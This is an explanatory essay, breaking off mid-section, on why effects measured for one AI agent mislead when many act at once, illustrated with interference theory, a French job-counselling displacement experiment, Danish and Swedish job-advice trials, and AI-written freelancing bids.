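# When many copies of an AI agent act at once: why effects measured for one agent mislead about the whole

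## What a measured effect assumes about everyone else

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as applying for jobs, bidding in auctions, setting prices or submitting documents. To find out whether an agent is useful, people usually compare those who have one with those who don't. This comparison can work well for predicting what happens when one more person gets an agent, but it can mislead about what happens when everyone has one, because users compete for the same jobs, pay the same prices and send their documents to the same readers. Statisticians call it *interference* when one participant's outcome depends on whether others receive the *treatment*, meaning whatever is being tested. Economists studied the same problem under the names of displacement and general equilibrium, mostly for job training and education, long before AI agents existed.

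### The no-interference assumption

In a randomised experiment, researchers decide by chance who receives the treatment and compare the average outcomes of those who received it and those who did not. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in every other respect, so a difference in outcomes larger than luck would produce comes from the treatment.

This relies on the idea of *potential outcomes*, which Imbens and Rubin (2010), in *Causality*, explain with the example of a headache. A person can take an aspirin or not, and the effect of the aspirin is the difference between the outcomes of those two choices. Nobody observes both outcomes for the same person, so a researcher needs several people, and uses the outcomes of those who took no aspirin to estimate what would have happened to the others without it.

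With more than one person, there are more possible treatments. Two people with headaches can both take an aspirin, neither can, or either one can alone, so each person has four potential outcomes. These may differ. Imbens and Rubin imagine two sufferers in one room, where the complaints of the person without an aspirin keep the other's headache going. Researchers get back to two outcomes per person by assuming no interference, which means that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. This is one half of the Stable Unit Treatment Value Assumption, or SUTVA. The other half is that the treatment comes in only one version. In *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference*, Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens (2017) trace the no-interference half to David Cox in 1958 and its usual modern wording to Donald Rubin in 1980. They add that the assumption is so ingrained that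 researchers often leave it unstated.

Whether it is reasonable to assume that treating one unit does not affect the others depends on the subject. Agricultural researchers make the assumption reasonable by leaving strips of unfertilised land, called guard rows, between their plots so that fertiliser does not leach from one to the next. Imbens and Rubin doubt it for large job-training programmes, whose trainees may compete for the same jobs. Most applied work still relies on it, according to *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026), and *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) describes marketplaces such as Airbnb as poorly suited to traditional experiments. It is hard to see how two agents applying for the same job could be separated the way guard rows separate plots.

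### Direct, spillover, total and global effects

Once interference is possible, each of n participants has 2ⁿ potential outcomes, one for every way of assigning the treatment (Hu, Li and Wager, 2021, *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects*). With 100 participants, that is about 10³⁰ each. Some simplification is unavoidable, and a common one is to assume that a participant's outcome depends only on their own treatment and the share of the others who are treated.

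Y(d, g) is a participant's average outcome, where d is 1 with the treatment and 0 without it, and g is the share of other participants who are treated. *Which Policy Effects Do Causal Estimators Recover?* (Demiroglu, 2026) uses this notation in testing standard estimators in a simulated market.

- The *direct effect* is Y(1, g) − Y(0, g), the change in one participant's outcome when only that participant's treatment changes.
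- The *spillover* is Y(0, g) − Y(0, 0), the change in an untreated participant's outcome because others have the treatment. It is *displacement* when the treated gain what the untreated lose.
- The *total effect on the treated* is Y(1, g) − Y(0, 0), which compares a treated participant with the same person in a world without the treatment.
- The *treated–untreated gap* is the average outcome of the treated minus the average outcome of the untreated in the same market. A simple experiment measures this.
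- The *global effect* is Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0), the average outcome if everyone has the treatment minus the average outcome if no one does.

Without interference, g makes no difference. The spillover is then zero and the other four quantities are equal, so "the effect" of a treatment is unambiguous.

The definitions come, with some changes of name, from a 2008 paper by the statisticians Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran. *Toward causal inference with interference* assumes that people are in separate groups and affect only others in their own group, and it compares groups with different treated shares. Its "indirect", "total" and "overall" effects compare any two shares. When the lower share is zero, the indirect effect is the spillover and the total effect is the one defined above. The overall effect is the global effect when it compares a share of one with a share of zero. The paper's "direct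 effect" is the treated–untreated gap, which differs slightly from the direct effect in the list, for a reason that is easier to see with numbers.

### One hundred applicants for ten jobs

Suppose 100 people apply for 10 jobs. Each applicant has a weight of 1, and using an AI agent doubles it. Employers hire in proportion to weight, so an applicant's chance is 10 times their weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Without agents, everyone has a 10% chance.

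Now one applicant gets an agent. The weights sum to 101, and the user's chance rises from 10% to 20/101, or 19.8%, a direct effect of 9.8 percentage points. The chance of each of the other 99 applicants falls from 10% to 9.9%. No survey would detect a loss that small, but the 99 losses add up to 9.8 points, equal to the user's gain.

Hu and colleagues call the sum of the effects of one participant's treatment on everybody else the *average indirect effect*. They prove that when each participant's treatment depends on a separate coin toss, the average direct and indirect effects add up to the change in the average outcome from slightly raising everyone's probability of treatment. Among the applicants, the two effects cancel no matter what share is treated, because there are always 10 hires.

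| Applicants with an agent | Chance with an agent | Chance without one | Gap (points) | Average chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10% | – | 10% |
| 1 | 19.8% | 9.9% | 9.9 | 10% |
| 50 | 13.3% | 6.7% | 6.7 | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | – | – | 10% |

Suppose next that a researcher gives agents to 50 of the applicants at random. The weights now sum to 150, so applicants with agents each have a 20/150 chance of a job, or 13.3%, and those without have 10/150, or 6.7%. The researcher could truthfully report that applicants with an agent were twice as likely to find a job, a gap of 6.7 points. But compared with a world without agents, where everyone's chance is 10%, the treated have gained only 3.3 points and the untreated have lost 3.3, so half of the gap is harm to the control group. The gap equals the total effect on the treated minus the spillover onto the untreated, here 3.3 − (−3.3), because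 the 10% baseline cancels.

When all 100 applicants have an agent, the weights sum to 200 and each applicant's chance is back at 20/200, or 10%, so the global effect is zero.

Each applicant still does better by keeping the agent. One who gave it up while the other 99 kept theirs would have a 10/199 chance, about 5%. The direct effect is still 5 points when everyone else has an agent, so each applicant has a reason to pay for one. If the agent costs anything, they all end up worse off by the price. Individual demand for an agent is therefore weak evidence that its general use does any good.

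The global effect is zero only if the number of jobs stays fixed. If better applications led employers to add two jobs once everyone had an agent, the global effect would be 2 points, still less than a third of the gap measured with 50 users.

The researcher could not have worked out the global effect from the trial alone. In a different market, people might find jobs without competing, with 6.7% succeeding unaided and an agent doubling anyone's chance. A trial with 50 users there would produce the same two averages, 13.3% and 6.7%, but the global effect would be 6.7 points. To tell the two markets apart, a researcher needs either outside knowledge of how people compete or outcomes at more than one treated share. This is why economists studying job-search help in France varied the share from one labour market to another.

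A small pilot is worse in this respect. If 10 of 10,000 applicants for 1,000 jobs use the agent, each user has just under a 20% chance of getting a job, and everyone else has just under a 10% chance. Together, the 9,990 non-users lose about one job. So the pilot gives the largest estimate of the benefit and almost no sign of the harm.

The trial with 50 users also shows why the gap and the direct effect can differ. Exactly 50 applicants have an agent, so an applicant with one faces 49 rivals who have one, and an applicant without faces 50. The gap includes this small difference in competition as well as the effect of the applicant's own agent. Averaged over the possible assignments, the gap is 6.7 points and the direct effect is 6.6. Sävje and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both make this point in general form, and note that the gap can be nonzero even if nobody's own treatment affects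 them. Suppose that 50 people out of 100 own a device that lowers everyone else's outcome by one unit and leaves the owner's alone. Each owner is affected by 49 devices and everyone else by 50, so the gap is one unit in the owners' favour. The difference between the gap and the direct effect disappears if a separate coin toss decides each participant's treatment, and it is usually small in large markets. A bigger sample does not, however, reduce the difference between the gap and the global effect.

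Ordinary experiments are still useful. Sävje and colleagues show that if interference is limited, meaning roughly that most people's treatment affects few others, the standard estimators come close to the average direct effect in a large sample, although the usual confidence intervals may be wrong. Munro, Wager and Xu (2021), in *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*, reach a similar result for large markets in which everyone affects everyone else through prices. A trial can therefore accurately guide a person deciding whether to use an agent, but someone deciding whether to release it to everyone needs the global effect.

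### When the spillover is positive

Displacement makes the gap between treated and untreated too large, but spillovers that help the untreated make it too small. Vaccination is the textbook example. Suppose 40% of an unvaccinated town catch an infection each winter, the vaccine protects perfectly, and vaccinating half the town slows the spread enough that only 20% of the unvaccinated catch it. A trial that vaccinated half the town would find a gap of 20 points, since none of the vaccinated fall ill. The global effect, of vaccinating everyone rather than no one, is 40 points. The trial misses half of this benefit because its control group also gets some protection.

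The direct effect is even more misleading here. Imbens and Rubin note that a vaccination is unnecessary for someone whose neighbours are all immune. The direct effect is therefore about zero near full coverage, even though that is when the vaccine has done the most good.

If enough buyers use shopping agents that compare every seller's price, sellers may have to cut prices for all their customers. Buyers without agents would then pay less too, so a comparison between the two groups would understate how much the agents had lowered prices. The direction of the error depends on how the participants affect one another, so researchers cannot correct a measured effect by reducing it by a standard amount.

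### How agents affect one another

This assumption can fail in at least six ways. Agents may compete for a fixed number of places, as the job applicants do. They may move a price that other people also pay or receive. They may make a signal useless. Once anyone can produce a polished cover letter, for example, an employer can no longer use it to tell who made an effort. A rival may change strategy, for example by adopting its own pricing program in response to a competitor's. Agents may crowd a road, server or queue that gets slower with use. And the institution that receives their output may charge a fee, limit submissions or stop accepting them.

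Several of these involve an *equilibrium response*, an adjustment of prices, beliefs, entry or rules that occurs only after many participants have changed their behaviour. For prices, Munro and colleagues divide a treatment's effect into two parts. The direct effect is the difference the treatment makes to a participant if prices stay fixed. The indirect effect is the product of three factors: how much the treatment adds to demand in excess of supply, how far prices must move to absorb that excess, and how much price changes affect people's outcomes. If any factor is close to zero, so is the indirect effect, and the ordinary trial is a fair guide to a general release. This would be true of an agent that helps people buy something in unlimited supply at a fixed price.

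The correction can be large. *General Equilibrium Treatment Effects* (Heckman, Lochner and Taber, 1998) studied tuition policy with a model of the whole American economy in which wages adjust to the supply of graduates. A tuition subsidy that draws many students into college increases that supply, which lowers graduates' wages and makes college less attractive. The paper found effects on enrolment roughly a tenth the size of those in studies of individual students. The exact size depends on how the model specifies the economy, but the mechanism is ordinary supply and demand.

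The problem is more acute for AI agents than for tuition, for three reasons. The first is that copies are cheap. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that the cost of training an AI system can be spread over millions of instances (running copies). By contrast, a job-training programme grows only as fast as it can find trainers.

Adoption is also fast. A company can give an agent to every user of a service with a single software release, and the treated share may rise from a few per cent to nearly everyone before a researcher finishes following up the first trial. By then, the direct effect measured among early users describes a market that no longer exists. Competition speeds adoption further, as with the applicant who would be left with a 5% chance. Hammond and colleagues nevertheless find that developers build and test their systems in isolation.

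The remaining reason is that instances resemble one another more than people do. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, measured this resemblance in a game. Groups of 20 players chose each day between two identical roads, and a road became slower as more of the group took it. The researchers recorded how often each player took the road that had been emptier the day before. When everyone saw the previous day's travel times, this rate had a standard deviation of 0.25 among 120 people, some of whom nearly always took that road while others nearly always avoided it. Among 100 agents running on one GPT model, the standard deviation was 0.09, close to the 0.08 that identical players choosing at random with the same average rate would have produced.

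### A changed average and a changed spread

This resemblance can cause a failure that is easy to confuse with the one in the job market. Among the applicants, an agent's average effect depends on the share who use one. A lone user gains 9.8 points, but that gain falls to nothing when everyone has an agent. Goli, Lambrecht and Yoganarasimhan (2022), in *A Bias Correction Approach for Interference in Ranking Experiments*, found a similar change on a hotel-booking site, where a ranking algorithm's performance varied with the share of visitors who saw its results. They estimated that simple comparisons were wrong by up to 15% for clicks and 29% for bookings.

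In other cases the average stays the same but the totals become extreme. Suppose the same 100 applicants each apply to one of two employers, and each employer has time to read 60 applications. Each applicant has an agent that picks each employer half the time. If the agents choose independently, a given employer receives between 40 and 60 applications in about 96% of hiring rounds, and more than 60 in less than 2%. If the agents share a model and the same information, and so always make the same choice, one employer receives all 100 applications in every round and leaves 40 unread, while the other receives none. Each employer still receives 50 on average over many rounds.

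No number of tests on one agent could reveal this, because in both cases the agent picks each employer half the time. The problem arises even though the choice of employer satisfies the no-interference assumption exactly, since no agent in the example responds to what the others do. The choices are *correlated*, meaning that they coincide because they have a common cause. The harm arises afterwards, when the agents arrive together at an employer with limited time.

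In the road game, average journey time measures both failures on one scale. If a share p of the commuters take road A, the average journey lasts 60 + 160(p − ½)² minutes, which is shortest when the roads are equally full. Over many days, the average excess above 60 minutes is 160 times the sum of p's day-to-day variance and the squared distance between its average and one half.

For 50 commuters tossing coins, the average of p is one half and the variance is 0.005, which gives an average journey of 60.8 minutes. Ezaki and colleagues also ran the game with 50 GPT agents. When the agents received no public report, nearly all of them changed roads every morning. Each road was almost full one day and almost empty the next, and journeys averaged 96 minutes even though each road carried about half the traffic over time. In another version, the agents received a daily tip naming the road that had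 been less crowded and warning that many other drivers might follow it. About 96% of them then stayed on the same road day after day, and journeys averaged 95 minutes. The delay is nearly the same in both versions, but it comes from the spread of p in the first and from a shift in its average in the second. Agents built on Claude Haiku and Gemini also avoided the recommended road more often after the warning, but they did not settle on one road, so the size of the delay depends on the model.

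The kind of failure you see can depend on what you count. Ezaki and colleagues average the share of agents who take the road that was emptier the day before. Without a public report, that share was a steady 96%, so by their measure the daily stampede is also a shifted average. An engineer who counted the cars on road A would instead find a correct average with a very large spread.

The two failures require different experiments. Researchers can detect a changed average by varying the treated share. In the example of the two employers, this would miss the failure if researchers recorded only average choices, which are one half at every share. To detect a changed spread, researchers have to let many instances act at the same moment on the same information, repeat this many times, and record the total from each run.

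## Job-search help in France: gains taken partly from other job seekers

One of the few direct measurements of displacement comes from a job-search programme in France. In 2007 the Ministry of Labour began paying private agencies to find jobs for young graduates who had been out of work for at least six months. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) studied whether the graduates who got this help found work at the expense of those who didn't.

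Each graduate who enrolled got a dedicated caseworker, who was supposed to meet them every week and look for suitable vacancies. An agency could earn 1,600 to 2,100 euros per graduate: a quarter on enrolment, 40% when the graduate signed a contract for more than six months, and the rest if the graduate was still employed six months later. Graduates who were offered help saw counsellors more often and got more help with CVs and interviews, but agencies were not noticeably more likely to put them in touch with a particular employer. The help mostly made people search better or harder, which is roughly what a job-search agent would do for its user.

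### Two random draws

The researchers sorted the areas of 235 public employment offices into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly assigned the areas to offer help to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible job seekers (those under 30 with at least a two-year degree), with one area at each level. Each month, they picked that share at random from each area's list of eligible people. Only those picked could enrol, and they were free to decline.

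An area with a treated share of 50% shows why both draws are necessary. Offers there were assigned at random, so comparing the two halves gives the gap between treated and untreated job seekers, Y(1, 0.5) − Y(0, 0.5). An ordinary trial measures only this gap and does not observe Y(0, 0), the outcome in a market without the programme.

Chance also decided which areas had the programme, so the outcomes of graduates in the 0% areas show how untreated graduates elsewhere would have fared without it. Subtracting these outcomes from those of untreated graduates in the programme areas gives the spillover. Adding the spillover to the gap between treated and untreated graduates in the programme areas gives the total effect on the treated.

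If the researchers had randomized only between areas, offering help to everyone in half of them and to no one in the rest, they could have estimated the global effect, Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0). But they could not have told whether a result near zero meant that the counselling was useless or that it helped each person at a rival's expense.

The share of job seekers treated in each area was also set at random, which matters because earlier researchers had compared places where the amount of help differed for other reasons. A region may well provide more help because its unemployment is high. The earlier results were mixed. Crépon and colleagues cite a British study of the New Deal for Young Unemployed that found no significant effect on untreated young people, and a French study in which training helped less where more people received it.

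The design assumes that the areas are separate labour markets. This seems reasonable, because in a national survey only 17% of eligible young people who found a job had moved to get it. If some displacement crossed into a 0% area, it would lower the baseline and make the measured spillover too small.

### What happened after eight months

Many people on the official lists already had jobs, so the main analysis covers the 11,806 survey respondents who did not report having one when the researchers made the draw. The outcome is a stable job, meaning a permanent contract or a fixed-term contract of at least six months. In areas without the programme, 37.6% of these graduates had a stable job after eight months.

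The table gives effects on this percentage in percentage points, with standard errors in parentheses. The true value probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate. In the two rows that split the labour markets by strength, the last column is the sum of the other two.

| Group and time of survey | Offered help, compared with untreated in the same areas | Untreated, compared with areas without the programme | Offered help, compared with areas without the programme |
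|---|---|---|---|
| All, 8 months | 2.5 (1.2) | −2.1 (1.3) | 0.3 (1.1) |
| Men, 8 months | 3.7 (1.8) | −4.3 (2.0) | −0.6 (1.8) |
| Women, 8 months | 1.9 (1.4) | −1.0 (1.8) | 0.9 (1.6) |
| Weak labour markets, 8 months | 6.6 (2.3) | −7.7 (3.0) | −1.1 |
| Other labour markets, 8 months | 1.5 (1.3) | −0.9 (1.4) | 0.6 |
| All, 12 months | 1.0 (1.2) | −0.1 (1.4) | 0.9 (1.2) |
| All, 20 months | −1.4 (1.2) | −0.4 (1.3) | −1.8 (1.1) |

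Untreated graduates in areas with the programme were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than graduates in areas without it. Most of the 2.5-point gap at the top left, between treated and untreated graduates in the same areas, was therefore harm to the control group. On average, graduates who were offered help were about as likely to have a stable job as they would have been without the programme. In an ordinary trial, the whole gap would have counted as a statistically significant success.

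Counselling still seems to have helped those who took it. Only 43% of the jobless graduates who were offered it enrolled. The researchers estimate that enrolling raised a person's chance of a stable job by 3.6 percentage points compared with areas without the programme, while those who declined lost 2.1 points, like everybody else without a counsellor. The average effect across everyone offered counselling was therefore a gain of about 0.3 points. The calculation assumes that people who enrolled would otherwise have suffered the same loss as people who did not. The effect of an offer depends on how many people accept it, but is not simply proportional to that number, because those who decline still face stronger competition.

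### How precise the estimates are

The loss of 2.1 points is significant only at the 10% level, with a 95% confidence interval running from a loss of about 4.6 points to a gain of 0.4. The interval for the net effect of an offer runs from −1.9 to almost 2.5, so the data cannot rule out a true benefit nearly as large as the ordinary trial would have shown. J-PAL's *Job Placement and Displacement* (2011), a preliminary note from a network of economists who run randomised trials, reported that the programme displaced nobody, but the final version, from April 2013, reversed this finding.

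If displacement is real, it should grow with the treated share. The point estimates follow this pattern, with untreated graduates losing 1.2 points in the 25% areas, 2.6 in the 50% areas and 3.9 in the 75% areas. But the standard errors are between 1.5 and 2.5, so these estimates are not distinguishable from one another or from zero. One reason is that the treated share varied much less among all young job seekers than among the eligible. On average only 19% of young job seekers were eligible, so going from 25% to 75% of the eligible raised the share of all young job seekers offered help by 9.5 points. About a third of those offered help enrolled, so the share with a counsellor rose by only about 3 points.

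The number of areas is another limit. People in one area are all affected by local events, such as a factory closing, and surveying more of them doesn't remove those effects from a comparison between areas. Dividing 235 areas among five shares leaves 47 for each, which is why the researchers resorted to pooling all the areas with a programme and comparing them with the 0% areas. Anyone who copies the design with a fixed number of areas has to decide how many shares to test and how many areas to assign to each. Intermediate shares are necessary because a 100% area has no untreated people left to compare, and using several shows how the spillover changes with the share treated. But each added share makes every estimate less precise, and having too few areas at 0% weakens the baseline for the whole calculation.

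Comparing the 100% areas with the 0% areas also gives a direct estimate of the global effect among eligible graduates. Graduates in the 100% areas were 2.0 percentage points more likely to have a stable job, with a standard error of 1.4. For fixed-term contracts alone, which were the cheapest way for an agency to earn its fee, the difference was 2.5 points and statistically significant. These results are more favourable to the programme than the pooled estimates, but they leave out the other four fifths of young job seekers, who may have lost jobs to the counselled graduates and whom the researchers could not follow.

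### Where displacement was strongest

Untreated graduates lost the most in weak labour markets. The researchers defined these as areas with above-average unemployment, and counted only people who entered the experiment between April and July 2008 and so were looking for work as the recession arrived. Untreated graduates there lost 7.7 points, against an insignificant 0.9 elsewhere, and the difference between the two losses is itself significant at about the 5% level. An ordinary trial would have found a gap of 6.6 points between treated and untreated graduates in these markets, more than four times the gap elsewhere. That finding might have led to a recommendation to concentrate the programme there, although on the point estimates an offer of help in these markets did no good.

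Evidence on who competes with whom is weaker. If counselled graduates take jobs from their nearest rivals, untreated graduates should lose the most in occupations where most applicants are like them, such as teaching and psychology, and the least in occupations such as roofing and hairdressing. In the quarter of the sample who sought the most graduate-heavy occupations, untreated graduates lost 4.0 points in fixed-term contracts, three times the loss in the full sample, but only half a point when the researchers counted all stable jobs. The difference between men and women is also hard to interpret, because Crépon and colleagues did not expect it and say they have no solid explanation.

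After a year, both the gains and the losses had disappeared. By 20 months, people who had been offered a counsellor were if anything slightly less likely to have a stable job than people in areas without the programme. Counselling seems to have helped graduates find work a few months sooner, while their rivals found it a few months later.

The programme's estimated benefit depends almost entirely on whether one counts the losses among eligible graduates who did not enrol. The estimates imply that for every 1,000 graduates who enrolled, 36 had a stable job at eight months because of the programme. The same areas contained about 2,300 eligible graduates who had not enrolled, and a loss of 2.1 percentage points among them comes to 48 jobs. The researchers warn against taking the net loss of 12 jobs seriously, since the margin of error easily includes zero, but they conclude that the programme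 had very little net benefit. Without the 0% areas, they would have credited it with 57 jobs per 1,000 enrolled. The programme cost 585 euros more per person than ordinary employment services, so each job found about four months early would have appeared to cost some 10,000 euros, which is expensive but still some return on the money.

### Automated advice in Denmark and Sweden

Software can give advice to every job seeker in a country at once, so the treated share can go much higher than it did in France. *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on all 92,098 people who were receiving unemployment benefits in Denmark on one day in March 2019. Recipients must log in to the public employment service's website every week, and the researchers changed what they saw there. One group saw the number of vacancies near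 their home in the occupations they had listed. A second saw up to three alternative occupations, which an algorithm chose from the moves that earlier job seekers had made successfully. A third saw both, and a control group saw general information about the site.

The researchers again made two draws. Nobody received advice in 10 of the 98 municipalities, 60% did in another 44, and 90% did in the remaining 44. Because people also look for work in the next town, they measured the share of people who received advice across each municipality and its neighbours together.

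The advice was sensible for any one person. It led people to apply in occupations that had, before the experiment, 7% to 8% more vacancies per job seeker than those the control group applied in. But its effect on hours and earnings depended on how many other job seekers also received it. Where fewer than half of job seekers got advice, those who did worked longer hours and earned more over the following year, by 8.5% to 9.5% for either kind of advice on its own. (*Direct and indirect effects of online job search advice*, an undated IZA World of Labor summary by the same researchers, gives the gain as "more than 5%".) Where more than three quarters got it, their hours and earnings were about the same as the control group's.

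A simple comparison over the whole country shows a 2% rise in earnings from the vacancy counts and no significant change from the other two versions, so an evaluator relying on it would have judged the advice nearly worthless. An evaluator running a small pilot would have judged it a great success. Each would have been right for the share of job seekers treated in their study.

In Denmark, unlike in France, the losses fell on the job seekers who received advice. Altmann and colleagues found no harm to the control group, who if anything did slightly better as more of the others received advice. Treated job seekers with similar profiles received similar suggestions and competed with each other in the same occupations, while the control group had less competition in the occupations the treated had left. In the notation used earlier, as g rose, Y(0, g) hardly moved and Y(1, g) fell to the same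 level. A researcher who looked for displacement only among the untreated would have found none and might have approved giving the advice to everyone, which on these estimates would have achieved almost nothing. The same could happen with job-search agents that share a model and so tend to rank the same vacancies highly.

The low-share estimate comes from a rather narrow group of people. Every municipality with any treatment had a share of 60% or 90%, so a local share below one half can arise only close to one of the ten municipalities without advice. Nearly all the treated people in low-share regions therefore lived next to one of those ten. To check whether these regions were unusual, the researchers looked at people who had been unemployed a year earlier, before the advice existed, and found no relation between their earnings and the share later assigned.

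A Swedish experiment gives a more encouraging answer. Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023, *How can AI improve search and matching*) added a recommender system to the country's largest online job board. The system made 59 million personal recommendations based on the vacancies each user had clicked on. The researchers randomised both job seekers and vacancies, in clusters, to look for crowding on either side of the market. Users who saw recommendations had 0.6% higher employment within six months, and the paper reports "limited congestion effects". The summary in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, goes further and describes the extra matches as coming without extra congestion.

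Recommendations based on individual clicks may have spread people over more vacancies than the Danish list of common career moves did. But the effect was only 0.6%, so even if half of it had been taken from other job seekers, the loss to each of them would have been very hard to detect.

### If firms can open new vacancies

The example of 100 applicants for ten jobs assumed a fixed number of jobs. An economist would object that real firms hire more people when good applicants become easier to find. In many standard models of unemployment, firms add enough jobs that helping some job seekers does not hurt the others.

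In Crépon and colleagues' model, counselling some job seekers hurts the others only if it lowers θ, the number of vacancies per unit of search effort in a market. Someone without a counsellor finds work at the rate f(θ), which rises with θ. Counselling multiplies a person's effective search effort by e, which is greater than 1, so a counselled person finds work at the rate e·f(θ). If firms can expand without their extra workers becoming less productive, they open vacancies until θ returns to its original level, and there is no displacement. If they cannot expand at all, θ falls until every job gained by one person is a job lost by another. In the intermediate case, managers and equipment are fixed for the time being and each new worker adds a little less than the last, so total employment rises by less than the gain among counselled people. This case also implies that displacement is worse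 in a slump, when employers' demand for workers limits hiring more than the difficulty of finding them does.

French firms could open vacancies throughout the experiment, yet untreated job seekers appear to have lost out, especially in weak labour markets. The objection is right about the assumption, but eight months was too short, or demand too limited, for firms to open enough vacancies for everyone.

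*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) estimates how much the response could matter by simulating a more extreme case, in which AI systems apply as workers and take the jobs themselves rather than applying on behalf of people. The simulation starts with 300 human job seekers and 25 firms with eight positions each. A human sends roughly one application per period, while an AI worker sends five and costs 70% of a human wage. With the number of positions fixed, the arrival of AI workers raises human unemployment by 23.7 percentage points. When firms can add positions, the number of positions grows from 250 to 312 and human unemployment rises by 4.1 points, about a sixth as much.

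The remaining sixth depends heavily on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Unemployment rises by 7.2 points if demand responds weakly and by almost nothing if it responds very strongly. Cheaper AI workers raise unemployment less than expensive ones in this market, because cheap labour leads firms to grow. AI workers who cost the same as humans raise it by 9.2 points. In the main version, the rise is 8.3 points at the start, 2.9 halfway through and 4.5 at the end, so an evaluator's answer would depend on the date of the survey.

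These results come from a simulation in which wages never change and simple rules stand in for the AI workers' decisions. Fofanah describes the parameters as stylised and attaches no real-world meaning to the totals. Still, the simulation shows that a calculation that holds positions fixed can overstate displacement several times over, and that some displacement can remain even when firms are allowed to respond.

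If an agent makes applying easier, employers may also respond by raising their standards instead of adding jobs. Bagga and Mann (2026) argue that when technology makes it easier for workers and firms to contact each other, firms become choosier and leave vacancies open for longer, and that AI has accelerated this trend.

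## AI-written applications on a freelancing platform

An AI writing tool may help its users get ahead of rival applicants, as counselling did for graduates in France. Unlike the counselling, it may also change what employers can learn from an application. If anyone can produce a good cover letter in seconds, employers may stop treating a good letter as a sign of a good worker, which would affect all applicants, whether or not they use the tool. Freelancing platforms are a good place to look for both effects because they record every application, interview and hire.

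### What individual users gained

The largest trial of writing help took place before chatbots were common. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025), in *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires*, studied 480,948 people who registered with an online labour market in June and July 2021. A random half wrote their profiles, which serve as résumés on the platform, with software that underlined errors and suggested corrections but could not write a profile for them.

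About 195,000 of these people completed a profile and got the platform's approval. According to the paper's first draft, from 2023, 3.09% of those without help found work within a month. The software raised this by 0.25 percentage points, or 8%. People who had help did not send more applications or ask for different pay, so the difference came from how employers reacted to their profiles. Employers were just as satisfied with the work of people who had help. Wiles and colleagues conclude that clearer writing helped employers see what applicants could do, without misleading them into hiring worse workers.

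Among the roughly 97,500 people who had help and an approved profile, 0.25 percentage points means about 240 more people in work. The trial can't show whether employers would otherwise have left those jobs unfilled or given them to someone else. Wiles and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect little displacement because newcomers compete with established freelancers. That reason seems to address who would lose work rather than how much. If the 240 jobs came from established freelancers outside the trial, the control group would lose nothing and the estimate would be accurate for newcomers, but total employment would not have changed.

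On 19 April 2023, the platform Freelancer.com launched a more powerful tool, the AI Bid Writer, which drafts a cover letter tailored to a job post with one click. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines 5.5 million applications for about 107,000 programming and marketing jobs between January and September of that year. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans had access, but they sent 85% of all applications. After the launch, workers used the tool for 17% of all letters, and employers could not see which ones. Workers sent more than three quarters of these letters within a minute of clicking, so for most purposes the tool was close to an agent that applies on someone's behalf.

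### Difference-in-differences

The AI Bid Writer was not assigned at random. Workers who pay for better plans probably differ from the others in experience and commitment, so a simple comparison would mix those differences with the effect of the tool. Cui and colleagues therefore used *difference-in-differences*, which takes the change over time among people who got the treatment and subtracts the change among people who did not.

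Suppose the chance of a callback (here, a private message from the employer) rose from 7% to 8% for workers with access to the tool and from 5% to 5.6% for workers without it. The estimated effect is 1 − 0.6, or 0.4 percentage points. Permanent differences between the groups don't affect the estimate because the method compares each group with its own past. Anything that changes both groups equally, such as a busy season, cancels in the subtraction. The estimate is right if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool.

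GPT-4 could have skewed this comparison, because OpenAI released it five weeks before the launch and workers on expensive plans may have been quicker to use it. To adjust for this, the researchers allowed GPT-4 to shift the two groups by different amounts, assuming the shift was over within a month. The adjustment halves the estimated effect of access on callbacks, from 0.87 to 0.43 percentage points.

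The researchers' figures imply that access led workers to use the tool for only about 12% of their letters. Dividing the 0.43-point effect of access by that share gives the effect of use. Using the tool raised the chance of a callback by 3.56 points from a base of 7.02%, an increase of about half. Cui and colleagues describe this as significant at the 10% level but not at the 5% level, although the standard error in their table, 1.7 points, would make it just significant at the 5% level. The effect faded after two months, even though the letters still matched the job posts better than before. The estimates for job offers were too imprecise to support a conclusion.

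Workers with and without access were applying for the same jobs, which breaks the no-interference assumption, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge. If the number of callbacks had been fixed, the 0.43-point gap would have consisted of a gain of 0.06 points for the 85% of applications that came from workers with access and a loss of 0.37 points for the rest. Negative spillovers widen the gap between the groups, as they did in France, so the estimate is more likely to overstate than understate what users gained. Cui and colleagues instead call it a lower bound because the spillovers are negative.

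The method's main strength, removing whatever affects both groups equally, creates a further problem. It removes the effect of a busy season, but also any shared effect of the tool. If employers came to distrust all cover letters equally, difference-in-differences would not detect it.

### What changed for everyone

Cui and colleagues looked for such a change by measuring how well each letter fitted the job. They counted the words it shared with the job post, giving more weight to rare words. Before the launch, a letter that fitted better by one standard deviation had a 15% better chance of winning the job. Afterwards, the correlation between fit and callbacks was 51% lower, and that between fit and offers was 79% lower.

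Employers relied more on the platform's ranking of applicants, which depends on past reviews. The correlation between a worker's rank and the chance of an interview rose by 5%, although the correlation with offers did not change. The increase is small compared with the fall for letters, but it favours established workers over newcomers with no reviews.

The researchers detected no change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or completed work. They call this result preliminary. It compares the whole platform before and after the launch, and having no separate market to show what would have happened anyway weakens the evidence. The total number of hires is also unlikely to change much, because an employer with one job usually hires one person, however good the letters are. That number could stay the same even if different people got the jobs.

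### Why a letter was worth reading

An argument the economist Michael Spence made in 1973 helps explain how a tool used for only 17% of letters could halve the value of fit across all of them. Spence argued that an action can be a credible signal of ability if it is easier for able people than for others.

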